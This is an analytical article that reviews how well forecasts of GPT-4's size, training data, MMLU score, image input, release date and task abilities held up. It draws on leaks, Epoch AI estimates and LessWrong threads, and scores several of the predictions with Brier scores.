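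Other work from the group points to the same source. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, the same range as the leak. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. It adds the cost of servers and networking to the $15,000 price of an A100, for a total of about $30,600 per chip. Dividing $800 million by that gives roughly 26,000 chips, close to the leaked 25,000.

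Epoch AI may have reached nearly the same estimate without the leak. McAleese's self-assessment, published in March 2023, four months before the leak, cites an earlier Epoch AI figure of 2.2 × 10²⁵. But McAleese later edited the piece, and it also contains an older guess that the forecast was too low by a factor of two, so the Epoch AI figure may have been added later. It is safest to treat the leak and the current estimate as one source.

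### The MMLU forecast with the leaked inputs

The leak also provides a way to ask whether better inputs would have fixed McAleese's MMLU forecast. The calculation here is an illustration and does not come from McAleese or any of the other forecasters. It puts 280 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens into the formula and the fitted line that McAleese used:

- Loss: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.087 = 1.830, compared with McAleese's 1.873
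- MMLU score on the line: 87.7%

The result is 1.3 points above the true score of 86.4%, and close to the 87% that Epoch AI's compute figure gave with the same method. The low inputs could again explain the whole error. Most of the improvement comes from the extra tokens, which lower the loss by 0.034, while the extra parameters lower it by 0.009, so underestimating the training data affected this forecast more than underestimating the model's size.

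The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models. The formula takes one parameter count, but a mixture of experts has two, total and active. Epoch AI's guide recommends using the active count to calculate compute, but the idle experts also help the model predict text. With all 1.8 trillion parameters, the same method gives 93%. Repeated tokens also weaken the evidence, because a model learns less from a passage the second time. With 280 billion parameters and only distinct tokens, at most 6.5 trillion, the method gives 84%.

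The line also fits the five models only loosely, and the leaked inputs are unconfirmed. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues matter even more, because with them and a refitted line, the leaked inputs give a prediction of only about 79%, which is as far off as before.

### Image input

McAleese predicted, based on the meetup notes, that GPT-4 would be a text-only model. This was wrong, and McAleese called it the most obviously incorrect forecast of the set.

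Before the release, a commenter warned that the notes were too old to deserve much weight and that recent news reports strongly suggested a multimodal model. Microsoft's German branch had announced that GPT-4 would handle video. The released model did not, but anyone who had expected a multimodal model because of the news would have made a better forecast than McAleese.

For some months after the release, most people could use GPT-4 only with text. OpenAI had demonstrated image input at the launch but, according to notes from a discussion with Altman that LifeArchitect.ai dates to June 2023, could not offer it to everyone until it had more chips. Outside reviews of the image version appeared that September. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was what the model could do.

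According to the leak, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 on text alone, then attached a separate component for images and trained the model on a further 2 trillion tokens. OpenAI had reportedly wanted to train a model on images from the start but thought the approach was not yet mature. If the leak is right, a forecaster with good information about GPT-4's early training could still have been wrong about whether the released model would accept images.

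### Release date and the training timeline

When asked in January 2023 when GPT-4 would come out, Altman refused to give a date and said OpenAI would release it when it was confident it could do so "safely and responsibly". McAleese expected a release around the middle of 2023, based on Metaculus, a site that combines many users' forecasts. The Metaculus forecast gave a 50% chance of release by May 2023 and about 93% by the end of the year. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, about three months earlier than McAleese expected.

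A commenter on *GPT-4 Predictions* added the odds from Futuur, a real-money prediction market. The two sets of odds are easy to compare using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | By May 2023 | Brier score | By the end of 2023 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
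| Metaculus | 50% | 0.25 | 93% | 0.005 |
| Futuur | 32% | 0.46 | 74% | 0.07 |

Metaculus did better on both questions, but the same release date settled both, so the result is weak evidence about which site is better in general. On the first question, Metaculus did no better than someone who answers 50% to everything.

Some LessWrong users had expected GPT-4 far too early, in 2021 or by August 2022. Predictions made shortly before the release were much more accurate. Microsoft's German branch said in March 2023 that GPT-4 would be released the following week, and it was. A rumour that month gave an exact release date that was two days off.

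By then some people were already using GPT-4 without knowing it, through Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. The chatbot seemed to reason better than ChatGPT, and commenters asked McAleese whether it might be GPT-4. McAleese thought there was too little information to tell. Another commenter doubted that Bing was the big leap McAleese had predicted, but suggested that Microsoft might be running a smaller model to save money.

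The forecasts of 2021 and August 2022 look more accurate when compared with the training timeline. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted a message in August 2026 that gave 8 August 2022 as the day training ended. If training took 90 to 100 days, it would have started around the beginning of May 2022, which fits the start date on LifeArchitect.ai and is later than gwern's guess of February. A forecaster who expected the model in August 2022 correctly predicted when training would finish but underestimated how long OpenAI would wait to release it.

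Gwern had suspected either a hidden advance or a failed project, partly because GPT-4's training ended so late, more than two years after GPT-3. Remarks by OpenAI's leaders from June 2023, quoted by LifeArchitect.ai, suggest failure. They said that after GPT-3 the company had "a whole year of failed attempts to exceed it" and had to rebuild all of its training software. Forecasters who expected the yearly releases of GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 to continue could not have known about those failed attempts.

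## What LessWrong users said GPT-4 would be unable to do

LessWrong users also forecast GPT-4's abilities, though these forecasts are harder to score than those about its size or release date. On 20 August 2022 a user called Algon posted *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, asking people to name the simplest task that GPT-4 would fail. Many gave a probability with their answer, and some returned in 2023 to try the tasks on GPT-4 or Bing Chat.

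One commenter pointed out a trade-off in predicting what GPT-4 would be unable to do. The more confident people are that it will fail at a task, the more surprised they should be if it succeeds. The commenter's favourite answer was multiplying five-digit numbers, because the task is unimpressive and they put the chance of failure near 50%.

### Ten of the predictions

The probabilities in the table are for GPT-4 failing at the task.

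| Task | Probability of failure | Later test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a short text letter by letter | 65% | Mostly right on sentences of 40 to 90 characters | Forecaster conceded a miss |
| Give today's date | 90%, then 80% | Right, because OpenAI puts the date in the prompt | Forecaster conceded a miss |
| Recognise pictures made of keyboard characters (ASCII art) | 85% | Roughly 20% right | Mostly correct forecast |
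| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% (4 to 1) | Good limericks, but the metre was unreliable | Forecaster claimed a win |
| Multiply two five-digit numbers | None given | Wrong when working step by step, right with staged prompts | Depends on the prompt |
| Explain how a new pawn rule would change chess | 70% | Plausible answers from Bing Chat | Probably a miss |
| Play an unfamiliar board game as well as a human beginner | 90% | Only much simpler games | No proper test |
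| Count how often a word occurs in a sentence, beyond single digits | Over 60% | Right, but the answer was 5 | No proper test |
| Remember that "mouse" now means "world" | None given | Right in one later attempt | Probably a miss |
| Mention the bees in the next review of a café full of bees | None given | Next review ignored them, the following three did not | Correct only if taken literally |

#### Text, dates and pictures

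The user who made the forecast about reversing text had watched GPT-3 fail three times on an 80-character sentence. On 9 March 2023, five days before the release, the user kept the 65% figure but specified that GPT-4 would probably be unable to reverse 100 characters consistently. The user added that success with 50 characters would not be a great surprise, and that a model that could run a Python program to reverse the text would not count.

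In the first test, another user gave Bing Chat "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" written backwards. This was too easy because the correct answer was a sentence found all over the internet. A better test used a new 76-character sentence about a cat that ate too much kibble. GPT-4 reversed it correctly in ChatGPT, while Bing Chat made two mistakes. The person who ran the Bing test took those mistakes as a sign that the model had learned the task, since a program would have made none.

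The forecaster then tried a 91-character sentence on Bing Chat, which garbled two words. The forecaster still counted the prediction as wrong, which was generous to the model because the forecast was about consistency. The result also depends on the length of the input. In *sergii s shortform*, the LessWrong user sergii later asked several models to reverse lists of numbers and found that GPT-4 could reverse 20 numbers but failed at 40.

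The forecast about the date started at 90%. The forecaster lowered it to 80% after another user pointed out that LaMDA, a Google language model, could already look things up on the web and that OpenAI had explored the same idea. GPT-4 could give the date without looking it up, because OpenAI writes it into the text the model receives before the user's question. The forecaster accepted that the forecast was wrong. A different user, who had made the same prediction without giving a probability, had said in 2022 that a built-in date feature would be "totally uninteresting".

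The forecast about ASCII art concerned recognising a picture from the characters themselves, so GPT-4's ability to accept images did not settle it. The forecaster tested GPT-4 on digits from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and on drawings from an art website. GPT-4 got very roughly 20% right, which was better than the forecaster had expected, but it almost always failed on complex drawings. The BIG-bench digits are doubtful evidence because, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, parts of the collection were accidentally included in the training data. Another LessWrong discussion, *Does anyone know whether GPT-4 successfully generates ASCII art?*, mentions signs that GPT-4 could not read words drawn in ASCII art.

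#### Multiplication

The user who predicted that GPT-4 would fail at multiplication said the middle digits would be wrong. When someone asked GPT-4 to work out 12,345 × 13,579 step by step, it gave 167,461,605. The correct answer is 167,632,755, so the first three digits and the last one were right and the five in between were wrong.

Another user then got the correct answer with three prompts. GPT-4 multiplied each digit of one number by the whole of the other, checked those products and added the right number of zeros to each, and then added them up one at a time. The forecaster had predicted that GPT-4 would fail even with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, unless it ran a program. GPT-4 passed on those terms, although the user had supplied the method.

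In another LessWrong thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a user extrapolated from GPT-3's arithmetic scores and estimated that a model would need about 400 trillion parameters to get most five-digit multiplications right. A reply suggested a different obstacle: GPT models often read several digits as a single token, which makes it hard to learn operations on individual digits, such as carrying. The staged prompts are evidence against the size-based estimate, because they changed how GPT-4 laid out its work, not its size.

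#### Games

The user Omid asked how chess would change if a pawn could move up to six squares on its first move. Omid gave a 70% chance that GPT-4 would be unable to name and plausibly explain an effect that was not immediately obvious. "The pawns become more powerful" would not count, because it is close to a tautology. GPT-3 gave exactly that answer at first, but did much better after a user added Omid's examples of bad answers to the prompt.

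Bing Chat also received the longer prompt. In one answer, it wrote that a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way becomes a big advantage because it can quickly reach the far end of the board and promote. Omid had listed almost the same point as an example of success, so the forecast was probably wrong, but nobody in the thread said whether it was.

One user was about 90% confident that GPT-4 would play worse than an average person if both learned an unfamiliar board game as complex as chess from the same explanation. A proper test would need a new game and a group of human beginners. A commenter replying to the forecast questioned how many people could learn chess from a purely verbal explanation.

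Users tried much smaller games instead. GPT-4 understood Wordle but played it poorly, and it seemed to ignore which letters were not in the word. It also failed at a game with four pebbles on a 2 × 2 grid, in which each player removes one pebble or two neighbouring ones and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 answered that the first player can force a win, but it is the second player who can. If the first player takes one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite. A user later posted a new answer and wrote that GPT-4 "solves it fine now", but another user pointed out that this answer was also wrong.

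#### Counting, mice and bees

The counting test used a sentence with five occurrences of "all", and GPT-4 counted them correctly. The forecaster had excluded single-digit counts, so the result did not show whether the forecast was right.

One user thought GPT-4 would be unable to remember an instruction that changed a word's meaning. For example, if told that "mouse" means "world", the model should answer that a mouse is bigger than a rat. GPT-3 answered "mouse" in 2 of 15 attempts with the instruction and in none of 15 without it. The user who ran this test said at the time that the result hinted that a better model might do it reliably.

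Charlie Steiner proposed testing GPT-4 with a café review that was ordinary except for the sentence "Entirely full of bees." Steiner expected that a person writing the next review would mention the bees and that GPT-4 would not. When users tried this on GPT-3, it failed to mention the bees in all three attempts. GPT-4 wrote the next four reviews and mentioned the bees in all but the first. Steiner was therefore right about the next review but wrong about whether GPT-4 could pick up such a detail. Some users doubted that people would mention the bees either. One user said they would have guessed that the first customer had seen a few bees and exaggerated.

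### Scoring three of the forecasts

Three forecasters gave a probability and judged the outcome themselves, which is enough to calculate a Brier score. The outcome is 1 if GPT-4 failed at the task and 0 if it succeeded:

- String reversal: (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42
- Today's date: (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64, or 0.81 at the original 90%
- Limericks: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04

The average is 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. It covers only three people from a thread with over a hundred comments, all of whom chose to come back and announce a result, so it doesn't show how well LessWrong users forecast overall. Algon had also asked only for things GPT-4 would be unable to do, so anyone who expected it to do well at simple tasks had little reason to post a forecast.

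The average also depends heavily on how strictly the forecasters judged. The limerick forecaster said one of Bing Chat's limericks rhymed and scanned well enough, but decided after further experiments that GPT-4 did not do so "reliably". Counting the good limericks as a success for GPT-4 would make the average 0.57. If the other two forecasters had been equally strict, they could have required GPT-4 to reverse 100 characters consistently and refused to count a date that OpenAI had supplied, which would have made the average 0.07.

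### Why the verdicts are unreliable

Many users tested Bing Chat because it was free, while GPT-4 on ChatGPT required a $20-a-month subscription. Bing Chat was already running GPT-4, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes, but Microsoft had added web search and a choice of "balanced", "creative" and "precise" modes. Web search would help little in reversing a new sentence, but it could easily supply a date or reveal plagiarism, the subject of another forecast.

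Users also disagreed about how much a tester may change the question. One had predicted that GPT-4 would get no more than 90% on questions where the logically correct answer conflicts with good advice, such as "Can you pat a wild grizzly bear?" Another user gave GPT-3 similar questions and told it to consider only logical possibility. GPT-3 was right in 4 of 5 attempts at a question about racial discrimination in hiring, but wrong in all 10 attempts at the one about the bear. The tester thought the questions were at fault, because "can" has several meanings. The forecaster replied that the point was to see whether the model could do the task as set, without altering it to be fair to the model.

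Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different verdicts. The first answer to a plain question shows what GPT-4 does for an ordinary user. To find out what it is capable of, a tester should allow any prompt that does not give away the answer. Under that rule, one success can refute a forecast that GPT-4 would be unable to do something, but repeated failures cannot quite confirm the forecast, because a better prompt might exist.

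The limerick forecaster dealt with this problem in another prediction, giving odds of 12 to 1 that GPT-4 would be unable to beat the forecaster at chess. GPT-4 would succeed if it won with the help of a program, written by anyone, that turned the moves so far into a prompt and GPT-4's answer into a move without doing any of the thinking. The forecaster had not yet tested the chess prediction when claiming the win on limericks.

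Other predictions were too much work to check. One user gave 95% to each of several predictions that GPT-4 would be useless for AI research. One was that if GPT-4 produced ten ideas for improving itself, an AI researcher would consider all ten very unlikely to work. A critic thought this was overconfident, since research papers contain plenty of obvious ideas that nobody has tried because they are expensive. Nobody in the thread reported persuading researchers to grade GPT-4's suggestions, which would have been necessary to check the prediction. Most of the forecasts with results are ones a user could test in a few minutes.

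### The most impressive things GPT-4 might do

In the companion thread, *What’s the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, the user bayesed asked people for tasks they thought GPT-4 had about a 5% chance of doing. They were supposed to make a task harder if they thought it was likelier than that. Impressive tasks, as bayesed defined them, were economically useful or comparable to a human expert's work, so reversing a long text would be surprising but not impressive.

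One user thought it at least 50% likely that GPT-4 would be accurate enough to teach people who were good at learning on their own. The user first gave a 5% chance that it would match a middling professional tutor in most subjects up to undergraduate level, which included asking what a student understood, correcting particular misunderstandings and choosing suitable exercises. The user then raised that estimate to 10 to 20%, and gave 5% to a tutor that could also give useful advice on graduate research questions.

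GPT-4's exam results are only partial evidence of whether it could tutor. It scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exams in biology and statistics and 4 in chemistry, so it knew much of the material. But an exam doesn't test whether a tutor can work out why a student is confused. A proper test would compare students taught by GPT-4 with students taught by people.

One LessWrong user suggested that GPT-4 might reach the grandmaster rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Four months later, the same user was 95% sure that no model would do so in 2023. OpenAI reported a rating of 392 for GPT-4, below the 5th percentile of contestants.

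One user looked beyond GPT-4 and expected an AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, within five years. Another replied that this would be "truly shocking" even within a decade.

### Nostalgebraist's argument and forecast

In *gpt-4 prediction*, nostalgebraist considered forecasting in the August thread that GPT-4 would be unable to understand Morse code, an unimpressive task that no earlier GPT model could do. The blogger decided against it because there was no basis for predicting whether the ability would appear at GPT-4's scale or a later one, so the result would have shown nothing about the forecaster or the model.

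The argument relied on research into how abilities change as models grow. Some abilities improve smoothly, while others stay near zero and then appear suddenly. The order in which abilities appear has little to do with how hard a task seems to people. For example, GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also determine whether even a large model succeeds at a task.

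The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives an example of this unpredictability. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to decide whether it was worth taking, based on the odds and regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do worse, but it reversed the trend.

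The example supports nostalgebraist's warning about individual tasks, but it is a single task that OpenAI chose to illustrate the point. OpenAI notes that other researchers had recently found a similar result, so a well-informed forecaster might have expected the reversal. The warning applies less to averages over many problems, such as the HumanEval groups whose pass rates OpenAI predicted well.

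Nostalgebraist's one forecast was that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". The blogger expected that, for at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would use it roughly as much as GPT-3 and for similar work, such as advertising copy and help with programming. Nostalgebraist thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to apply language models, and compared OpenAI to a company selling nuclear reactors controlled by thousands of unlabelled knobs. Training a model to behave like a helpful assistant would, on this view, attract new users but hide the difficulty. Nostalgebraist predicted that an employee at an ordinary company would try GPT-4, find that it didn't work as expected and use something else.

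The blogger also proposed a rough test. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow dramatically in 2023 and 2024, and either that projection or the forecast would come true, but not both. Willison (2024) quotes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's monthly revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, 18 times as much as at the beginning of 2023.

By this test, the forecast was wrong about the amount of use. It is less clear whether it was wrong about the kind of use, because the revenue came from all of OpenAI's models and the figure is from five months after the forecast's one-year term ended. OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in sales for 2024, with $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology. Most of the projected sales were therefore from the assistant format, which nostalgebraist had thought would attract users but not make GPT-4 much more useful to businesses.
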